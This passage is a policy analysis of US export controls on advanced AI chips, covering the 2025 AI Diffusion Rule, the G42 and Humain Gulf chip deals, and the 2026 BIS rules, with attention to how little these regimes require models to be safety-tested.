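None of this shows whether anyone tested the resulting model. Executive Order 14110 required Commerce to collect the results of American developers' safety tests, but for foreign customers the 2024 proposal would have required information only about the training run and the security of the weights. Commerce could have added a question about evaluations to the form, but the cloud provider would have had to rely on the developer's answer, since it has no particular expertise in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

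Banks face a similar limit and partly get round it by relying on other authorities. When a money-transfer business opens an account, an American bank is expected to check that the business has registered with the Treasury and holds any state licence it needs. The bank does not inspect the business itself. A cloud provider could likewise ask for a certificate of evaluation before renting out a very large cluster, and suspend the account if the certificate lapsed. But a regulator or an independent tester would first have to examine the developer's models and issue the certificate.

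## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and its security standards

In October 2024 BIS began offering a certificate to foreign data centres. The certificate covered how the centres guarded their chips, but not which models their tenants trained. Three months later BIS built it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for selling advanced chips to every country. No government has tried more broadly to make access to compute depend on standards that a buyer can meet.

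### Approving data centres in advance

BIS already had a validated end user programme for companies in China and India. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in other countries that needed a licence for advanced chips, except countries under an American arms embargo.

An operator applying from Tarsia, the imaginary country from earlier examples, would have had to list its current and potential customers, describe its dealings with any company on an American blacklist, and explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines. It would also have needed a plan for investigating and reporting incidents, and an estimate of how much compute each kind of use required. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would then have reviewed the application.

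The reviewers would also consider Tarsia's export controls and whether its government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use of the technology". The Emirati company G42 had already given similar assurances to get American chips.

An approved operator had to let American officials inspect its site. It also had to report twice a year on how it and its customers were using their compute.

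BIS could suspend or revoke an approval. But under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an applicant that failed could still apply for ordinary licences, so it was no worse off than before. The programme offered companies with good security a faster route, and the Diffusion Rule made their advantage over other companies much larger.

### Three groups of countries

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mostly on the destination.

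Eighteen allies and partners could buy AI chips without limit. They included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. About 120 other countries faced caps. Exports to China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo remained subject to a presumption of denial, whatever the quantity.

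The White House said the 18 had strong protections for technology, and technology sectors aligned with American security and foreign policy interests. A country could improve its protections by changing its laws, but the US government judged whether its technology sector was aligned. The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was in the capped group along with Israel, India and Singapore.

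Each capped country could buy computing power equal to about 50,000 advanced GPUs. Officials would approve licences by default until the country reached that amount, and refuse them afterwards. Because the cap limited total computing power, a country could buy fewer chips if they were faster. For example, 20,000 chips with 2.5 times the performance of the reference chip would fill the allocation.

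A government could double its chip cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement with the United States. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. That list does not include regulation of AI models.

Three other routes avoided the cap:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could order up to about 1,700 GPUs without a licence. The White House said that most orders were of this size, especially those from universities and hospitals.
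- **Universal approval.** A company headquartered in the United States or an exempt country could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries.
- **National approval.** A company headquartered in any country that was not under embargo could get approval to build in a named country, with up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporters would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are private) abroad if its training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

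### What approval would have added

Suppose Tarsia is in the capped group and a Tarsian company wants 40,000 chips. Other Tarsian buyers have already used 30,000 of the country's 50,000-chip cap.

The company can buy 1,700 chips immediately without a licence, and they don't count toward the cap. It needs a licence for any more, and only 20,000 chips remain under the cap, so it can expect to get about half of what it wants. If Tarsia's government signs an arrangement and the cap rises to 100,000, the company could get its whole order. But its security would have little to do with that, since a careless competitor could use the same allocation. If the competitor ordered first, the careful company might get nothing.

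Chips bought by a company with national approval did not count against the country's cap. With that approval, the Tarsian company could buy its 40,000 chips and then up to 280,000 more, however many its competitors bought.

Under *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rule's standards, a company based in a capped country also needed, to qualify, an arrangement between its government and the United States. If either government later withdrew, the company could lose its approval even if its data centres had passed every inspection.

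An American cloud provider with universal approval could have put up to 7 percent of its controlled chips in any one capped country, such as Tarsia, and up to 25 percent in all capped countries together, as long as it kept at least half in the United States. A provider with 2 million chips could therefore have installed 140,000 in Tarsia, nearly three times the standard cap for the whole country. The Tarsian company could have rented some of these chips, but it could never have gotten universal approval itself, however good its security, because it was headquartered in a capped country.

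There was also a limit on what the chips could do. An approved company needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold anywhere outside the United States and the 18 exempt countries. If each of its 320,000 chips could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it achieved 40 percent of that speed in practice, such a training run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (320,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 780,000 seconds

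or about nine days. So the Tarsian company could have owned enough compute to train a frontier model in under two weeks without having the right to do it. BIS was open about this. Its announcement quoted Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, saying that the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries.

### The 19 conditions

The standards fill 19 numbered paragraphs, and many are precise enough for an auditor to check.

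For cybersecurity, a data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level the US government uses for cloud services that handle its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rooms holding the servers could have no windows. The operator needed guards on patrol at all hours, or intrusion sensors with a response within 15 minutes. It also had to be able to detect tampering and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

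The operator had to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models on devices that held no other organisation's data. It also had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed for security. For weights that fill one terabyte, that works out at

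10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

which is slower than many home internet connections. An engineer can measure that rate and say whether the operator complies.

Other conditions concerned China and the other embargoed countries. An applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there. It had to follow American limits on investment in Chinese technology, even if it was not American. It also had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and nearly all Chinese ownership stakes in itself. No one who had worked for the Chinese government or military could have unescorted access to the data centre, and former employees of private Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

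The reporting duties mostly served to track chips. Twice a year, the operator had to account for the chips at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged or resold. It had to report theft or tampering during shipment within 30 days, keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition. Companies seeking national approval also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* suggests measuring how long signals take to travel to nearby secure servers, which is similar to the location check that Burga wanted chipmakers to build in.

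The human rights conditions dealt more directly with what customers did. An applicant needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, and had to ensure that nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. This would have been hard to enforce because the White House expected approved national companies to serve their own governments, and some governments in the capped group censor and spy on their citizens. A state-backed operator in one of those countries would have had to refuse such work from its own government, or BIS would have had to overlook it.

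BIS could punish a breach by revoking approval in one country or worldwide, and by refusing later licences.

### Guarded models that nobody had to test

None of the 19 conditions required anyone to test whether a model could help a user build a weapon, or whether it behaved as its developer intended. The closest condition was a duty to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely, which is about protecting AI systems from attackers. The incident plans were part of an operator's information security plan. The conditions did not require a tenant to tell anyone if it discovered that its model gave good advice on making nerve gas.

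The standards also left developers free to publish their weights. A closing paragraph says that nothing in the standards prevents the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer could therefore keep a model in a guarded, windowless facility for months and then post it online untested.

This fits poorly with some of the dangers BIS cited to justify the rule. The rule's opening pages (FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) describe how a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts instructions for making weapons and help them when something went wrong.

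BIS may have had good reasons to stop there. Open publication has large benefits for research, and requiring tests abroad that American developers did not face at home would have looked hypocritical. Still, nearly all of the "safety and security mitigations" that BIS had promised to reward were security measures, and many of the rest were loyalty or diversion conditions.

### Allies kept their chips and outsiders could earn some

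The rule did little to penalise allied companies for poor security. A British company could buy as many chips as it could afford for a data centre in Manchester without meeting any of the 19 conditions. It had to meet them only if it wanted universal approval to build in capped countries. Poor security could lose it that approval, but it could still buy chips for use at home. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote its safeguards rule so that Germany and Japan had to comply.

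The rule did more for outsiders, whose conduct it rewarded substantially. A Tarsian company that improved its security could go from competing for a share of 50,000 chips to having an allowance of 320,000. But the company also had to remove Chinese equipment, and its government had to reach terms with Washington. A careful company that kept its Huawei network would not have qualified, and companies based in China could not apply.

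The standards therefore applied most strictly to the companies Washington trusted least. This makes some sense if the danger is chip diversion, which is probably more likely in some countries than in others, but much less if the danger is an untested model.

### Opposition and defence

*The Parting Blow* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that American technology companies warned against the rule before it appeared. *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (Nextgov, 2025) reports that Nvidia opposed it as soon as BIS announced it, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, which rents out compute around the world, made a similar case. Both companies had sales to lose, though that does not make them wrong. Their most serious argument was that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This was more plausible as a long-term risk than an immediate one, because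 China could not yet supply enough advanced chips.

Governments objected to their place in the ranking. Two European commissioners said on the day of the announcement that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that selling to them was an opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers also complained. In the Polish government's view, Poland had done what the United States asked on defence, yet had been grouped with countries that had no American alliance.

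The rule's defenders thought the caps would bind very few buyers. Ordinary customers could use the small-order exception, and companies planning very large data centres could seek approval. BIS would also learn where the largest clusters were. Officials argued that a single published framework would give foreign governments and companies more clarity. Anthropic, which favours tight controls, supported the rule in the spring of 2025. It wanted to lower the number of chips a buyer could order without a licence, to make smuggling harder, and to allow more chips for capped countries whose data centres had strong security.

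Microsoft took a middle position, asking the new administration in February 2025 to keep the security standards but drop the country caps. Partners resented the caps more than any other part of the rule, but the caps also gave companies a reason to seek approval. If the Tarsian company could get 40,000 chips under ordinary licences, it would have little reason to hire guards, replace its network equipment and pay for an annual audit. A rule without caps would have needed another way to get companies to meet the standards, such as making them a condition of every large licence.

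That alternative would probably have been fairer too. BIS could have required the same standards of any data centre above a certain size, whether in Manchester or Tarsia, without ranking countries outside the embargoed group. It may have avoided this approach because it would also have had to inspect data centres in the closest US allies.

### Four months, then a long repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet its detailed requirements for cybersecurity, model weights and staff vetting. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

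BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The replacement was slow to arrive. BIS issued new guidance on Huawei's AI chips and on preventing diversion alongside its announcement, so the administration set aside the security standards while adding to its warnings about China.

The rule remained formally in force for the next 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, since a press release had suspended the rule without repealing it. In June 2026, the worldwide licence requirement still appeared in *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations.

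BIS drafted a replacement and sent it to the White House as a final rule for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier government agenda had described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. It referred to rescinding only portions of the Diffusion Rule, which left open the possibility that some of the standards would survive.

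Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the formal repeal came in November 2026. It was part of the same BIS rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. The repeal ended the general caps and the list of 18 exempt countries.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so it is unknown how many operators in capped countries would have paid for windowless server halls and annual audits to get more chips, and how many would have bought from Huawei instead. It is also unclear how many governments would have signed arrangements to double their caps. Some might have refused to align their export controls with those of the United States, which would have left even their most careful companies unable to get national approval.

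The lack of any enforcement record matters most for revocation, because BIS never had to decide whether to withdraw approval from a company that had failed an audit but belonged to a government Washington wanted to please. BIS might have spared a large Gulf or Indian operator, much as nuclear suppliers made exceptions for India and Pakistan. The political fight of early 2025 doesn't show what BIS would have done, because the partners who complained mostly objected to the caps and the ranking, and no operator had yet failed an inspection.

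## The Gulf chip agreements

The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied one published set of standards across most of the world. American officials have instead negotiated with Gulf buyers one at a time. According to Fortune (2025), the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2023, because officials feared China could get them through intermediaries. Chips for Saudi Arabia needed licences too. The two main buyers were G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

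### Microsoft's investment in G42

Huawei used to supply G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out these purchases, according to Fortune (2023). Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

Microsoft (2024) said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern its and G42's work on security and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the two governments.

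Microsoft published a description of the agreement but not its terms. Microsoft and G42 promised to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure, trusted and responsible development and deployment of AI, and to obey laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The promise of responsible development is the nearest thing to a safety condition in any of the Gulf deals. But Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention any test that a model must pass or any incident that G42 must report, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise requires more than obeying existing law.

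Under other terms of the deal, G42 would follow a know-your-customer rule to identify who was using Microsoft's technology, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024). Microsoft could also fine G42 for breaches, enforce the fines through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Smith called the provisions for the Commerce Secretary's approval "informal".

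A private contract gave the United States a way to enforce terms abroad without relying on Emirati courts. But Microsoft has a conflict of interest as the enforcer because it owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services. A heavy fine on G42 would reduce the value of Microsoft's own investment and anger an important customer.

The most concrete demands concerned China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that the Biden administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break with China entirely. In September 2024, Microsoft and G42 said they were carrying out the agreement under both governments' oversight, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). They also announced new centres, partly to promote responsible AI, but G42's supply of chips did not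 depend on them.

### A campus announced before its terms

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 is developing a 1-gigawatt part of it, called Stargate UAE, with several American companies.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the two governments reached a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and most of the rest to American companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Chip Exports to UAE Led by Trump Stalled*. G42's share alone would have been 100,000 chips a year, twice the Diffusion Rule's standard cap for the whole country.

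A safety condition that applied only to G42 would therefore have missed about four-fifths of the chips. To cover the campus, the United States would have had to impose the same condition on American companies operating there.

The announcement came before the two sides had settled the conditions. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not yet disclosed, or perhaps even determined, crucial details. By July 2025, worries about China were holding up the exports. Middle East Eye reported that American officials were also debating whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser.

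Announcing the chips first probably weakened the American position, because the president had publicly committed to a sale that officials would have had to block. The officials still delayed it for six months.

The UAE also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the campus agreement provided for matching investment in American infrastructure, according to Particle.news's summary, *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges. If so, investment was in effect a condition of the sales, even if the licences did not mention it.

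### The licences of November 2025

Microsoft received a licence to send Nvidia chips to its own data centres in the UAE before G42 got one. Smith attributed the licence to efforts to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Just Security estimates that this was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At the same ratio, the full Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 1.75 million chips. Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 chips over three years, so its licence covered less than 6 percent of that number.

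Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements and would monitor compliance, so some details may have been unsettled when the department announced the approvals.

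The requirements are hard to classify because the government has named them without describing them. The security measures could serve safety, diversion control or both. The reports could cover missing chips or dangerous models, though the officials' stated worries about China make missing chips much more likely. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which supported expanding AI partnerships in the Gulf, recommended that the department set out a clear roadmap for exports and publicise the requirements.

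### Monitoring that G42 volunteered

In February 2026 G42 offered to let American officials see more of how customers used its chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The company had also agreed to build a "common operating picture" through which American policymakers could confirm that nobody was misusing its UAE clusters. Helberg stressed that the arrangement was voluntary and suggested that it might spread through Pax Silica, the American-led coalition the UAE had joined a month earlier.

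The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as if it already existed, tracking every workload and every "token" (a small unit of text that a model processes) and verifying in real time that only authorised customers have access. The State Department was more cautious, saying after a meeting in late March that G42's "Regulated Technology Environment" was operational but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

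If the system works as the embassy describes, it would be a stronger check on diversion than a twice-yearly inventory, because it could detect a barred customer who uses the chips remotely. It would not show whether a permitted customer's model was safe. A regulator might be able to use the same records to find large training runs and ask for test results, but Helberg presented the system only as a way to enforce export controls.

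### Access without a licence

In July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for G42 altogether. It moved the UAE into a group of countries made up mostly of NATO members and other American allies. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips there without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies in general
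- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS considers their "compliance capabilities and track record", along with American security and foreign policy interests. It also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

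BIS gave several reasons for the change. The UAE had supported the United States in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It was the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and its investments in the United States were worth over $1 trillion. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that an American export control officer works in the country. BIS did not mention how anyone tests AI models or report any inspection results for G42's data centres.

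The UAE's export controls may well have improved, but that can't fully explain its upgrade. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel did not join the group. Eight months earlier, G42 and Humain had received licences for the same number of chips, with the same public description of the conditions. G42 then gained an advantage over Humain, and BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's military and commercial value to the United States. BIS has offered no evidence that Humain's security was worse than G42's.

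Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. G42 would not comment.

The demand for American ownership could help prevent chip diversion by giving Washington more oversight. But it is mainly a test of loyalty, since changing G42's shareholders wouldn't change the guards, customers or models in its data centres.

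### Chips delivered and chips promised

Deliveries have lagged far behind the announcements. Just Security reported that only an unspecified "first batch" of chips had reached G42 when the July rule appeared. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that in late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected to start operating that year.

Humain received at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025. By August 2026 it was also serving customers on AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026) reported that in October Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 more chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. The plan covers 84 megawatts, 50 of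 them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Licensing caused only part of the delay. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and by August Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline for months. Just Security calculated that a six-month construction delay, moderately higher building costs and war insurance would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. The risk of attack also reduces American leverage, because chips are worth less to a buyer that may be unable to run them safely.

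### Sorting the terms

Money matters so much in these deals that payment is worth listing separately from other loyalty conditions.

| Term | Kind | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| G42 drops Huawei and cuts other Chinese ties | Loyalty, partly diversion | Company statements and press accounts |
| G42 checks who uses Microsoft's technology | Diversion | A press account |
| G42 and Microsoft develop and deploy AI responsibly | Safety | A general promise, with no stated test |
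| G42 and Humain meet security requirements | Diversion, perhaps safety | That the requirements exist |
| G42 and Humain report to BIS | Probably diversion | That the requirements exist |
| G42 tracks workloads and verifies users | Diversion | An outline of a voluntary plan |
| G42 and Core42 become American companies or reapply | Loyalty | The rule and its deadline |
| The UAE invests in the United States | Payment | The pledge; its link to licences comes from press reports |
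| G42 moves its data platform to Microsoft's cloud | Payment, to Microsoft | Microsoft's announcement |

The only term clearly aimed at safety is one of the vaguest, while the ownership term has a date and a stated consequence.

### What case-by-case deals can do

These deals have some advantages over a general rule. Officials can set terms that address their concerns about a particular buyer, and they don't need a treaty or a new law. They can also release the chips in batches and withhold the next batch if the buyer breaks its promises.

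G42's behaviour suggests that this kind of pressure works. While it was waiting for chips, it moved away from Huawei, accepted outside checks and offered to monitor its own customers. BIS could have used the same method for safety by telling G42 that it would license a second 35,000 chips only after outside testers had evaluated any large model trained on the first 35,000. G42 wanted about 100,000 chips a year, so it would have had a strong reason to agree, and the testing would have been a much smaller burden than replacing its equipment or selling a majority of its shares.

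But officials can use this method only while they control the next shipment. Just Security points out that under the July rule, neither the conditions on G42's earlier shipments nor the limits on Chinese remote access that BIS had imposed through licences still apply. General restrictions on dangerous uses and barred users remain, and the November 2026 remote-access rule added a general limit on serving Chinese companies. The terms specific to G42 were easier to lose because they existed only in its licences. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July upgrade.

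### What secrecy costs

A company in Kenya or Brazil that wanted the same access could not copy G42's security measures, because the requirements are secret. It could see that G42 left Huawei, and that the UAE supported an American war and invested heavily in the United States. Other buyers therefore have little reason to improve their safety practices, even if some of the secret terms are good. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends formal oversight and a single "principled, and scalable" framework in place of separate deals.

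Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Months before the chip agreement, an Emirati company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and its partners. In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate whether financial conflicts of interest had influenced the deal. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Published conditions and inspection results would have let outsiders check whether G42 had earned its access.

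After the July upgrade, the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) released a letter complaining that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. The earlier licensing process had at least required officials to debate that risk. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule did not allow for that debate within the administration.

BIS will have another chance to set terms at the April 2027 deadline. If G42 has not become an American company by then, BIS will have to consider G42's compliance record and could ask how the company tests its models. If G42 has found American owners, it can keep its access without explaining its testing.

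## The American chip rules of 2026

While American officials were settling terms with G42, BIS was changing the general rules. In January 2026 it made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. In the spring it abandoned a draft rule that would have set terms for buyers worldwide according to the size of their orders. In November it restricted chips for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The January and November rules put many conditions on buyers, but neither requires anyone to test an AI model.

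### Selling the H200 to China

The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter has to certify nine points to BIS about the chips, the buyer and the American market.

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 H200s. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. The total computing power of the H200s sold to China and Macau also can't exceed half that of the H200s American customers have received. If American customers have received 400,000, China and Macau together can have at most 200,000. This limit doesn't depend on how well the Shanghai company runs its data centre.

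The laboratory that checks each shipment needs to test only a sample of the chips. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. A government that wanted independent tests of AI models could borrow these eligibility rules for its testers.

The security requirements are looser. The exporter must describe the Shanghai company's physical security, but the rule sets no standard comparable to the Diffusion Rule's requirements for windowless rooms and annual audits. BIS receives the company's own account of how it screens customers. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use.

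One provision does concern models. If the Shanghai company rents out its H200s, the exporter must verify that neither the company nor its customers will transfer the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing its model's weights, which several leading Chinese developers routinely do. The Diffusion Rule had expressly allowed publication. The provision controls only who receives the weights, so the customer could still offer an untested model to millions of people through an app.

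BIS promises to check the exporter's statements routinely, by any method it considers appropriate. The laboratory test is fairly easy to check because it happens on American soil, but anything that happens in China is much harder. American officials need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to visit a buyer there. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and an auditor would need such data, including customer lists and access logs. A visit without those records would prove little, because an inspector might count all 10,000 chips in their racks while a military institute was using them over the network. BIS could refuse the next shipment if it suspected this, but it would probably be acting on intelligence reports rather than an audit.

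Oddly, the rule treats Chinese companies better at home than abroad, because BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The Shanghai company could get a licence for its own data centre but be refused one for a subsidiary in Malaysia, even though American officials could probably inspect the subsidiary more easily.

### A draft that asked more of bigger buyers

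The replacement for the Diffusion Rule that BIS withdrew from White House review in March 2026 was probably the draft that Bloomberg and Reuters described early that month, under which buyers would have had to offer more as their orders grew. By Bloomberg's account, there were roughly three levels:

- **Up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.** Buyers would have faced a fairly simple review, with some exemptions.
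- **Larger clusters.** Buyers would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to disclose their business models or admit American inspectors.
- **More than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country.** The buyer's government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI.

Order size is a better starting point for a safety condition than nationality, because a cluster of 200,000 chips can train a dangerous model in any country. Inspectors already visiting a site could also have asked how its tenants tested their models, although neither news organisation reported such a requirement.

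For the largest buyers, however, the conditions would have included investment. The Commerce Department said at the time that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind its Middle East agreements, and the investment demand looks like part of that approach. It would have left the United States with less leverage to require safety practices. Bloomberg also reported that only allies could have reached the top level, so a non-allied country, however careful, would have been limited to fewer than 200,000 chips per company.

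### A rule written outside BIS

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The 132-page rule took effect without the usual advance public comment period, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

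The rule appeared the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it probably didn't produce the whole rule, which the law firm Wiley called "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

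The gap it addressed was old. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026), the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China dates from November 2023, but BIS had to confirm it in May 2026 because its retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt. Those companies could still rent the chips from someone else, however. Wiley notes that BIS issued advice on computing capacity in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014.

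### Renting to Chinese companies

Suppose a data-centre operator in Tarsia, the imaginary country from earlier examples, orders American chips and plans to rent some to a Chinese developer. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country will get more than 12,000,000 TPP there, even if they rent through a reseller.

Morrison Foerster points out that if the data centre later switches to Chinese customers, whoever then holds the chips must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. A Tarsian server maker also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a mostly foreign product, though many other American export controls exempt products with only a small share of American content.

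BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A Singapore-registered start-up with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese for this purpose, so checking the address on its contract is not enough.

The operator can still apply, and BIS reviews these applications case by case. BIS could in principle approve a Chinese customer on condition that outside testers evaluate its models, but it has given no sign of wanting to. Its stated aim is to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and a Chinese model trained on those chips would frustrate that aim however well it was tested.

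### How much computing the threshold allows

An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The GB300, which G42 and Humain received permission to buy, can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Multiplying by four gives a score of 60,000, and

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

The threshold of 200 GB300 chips is fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. Each Gulf company may buy 35,000 chips, or 175 times the threshold. The American rules count a chip's highest score, which for the GB300 is based on its speed at 4-bit work. Developers use 4-bit work mostly to run models. The chip's 8-bit speed would give a score of about 40,000 and a threshold of 300 chips.

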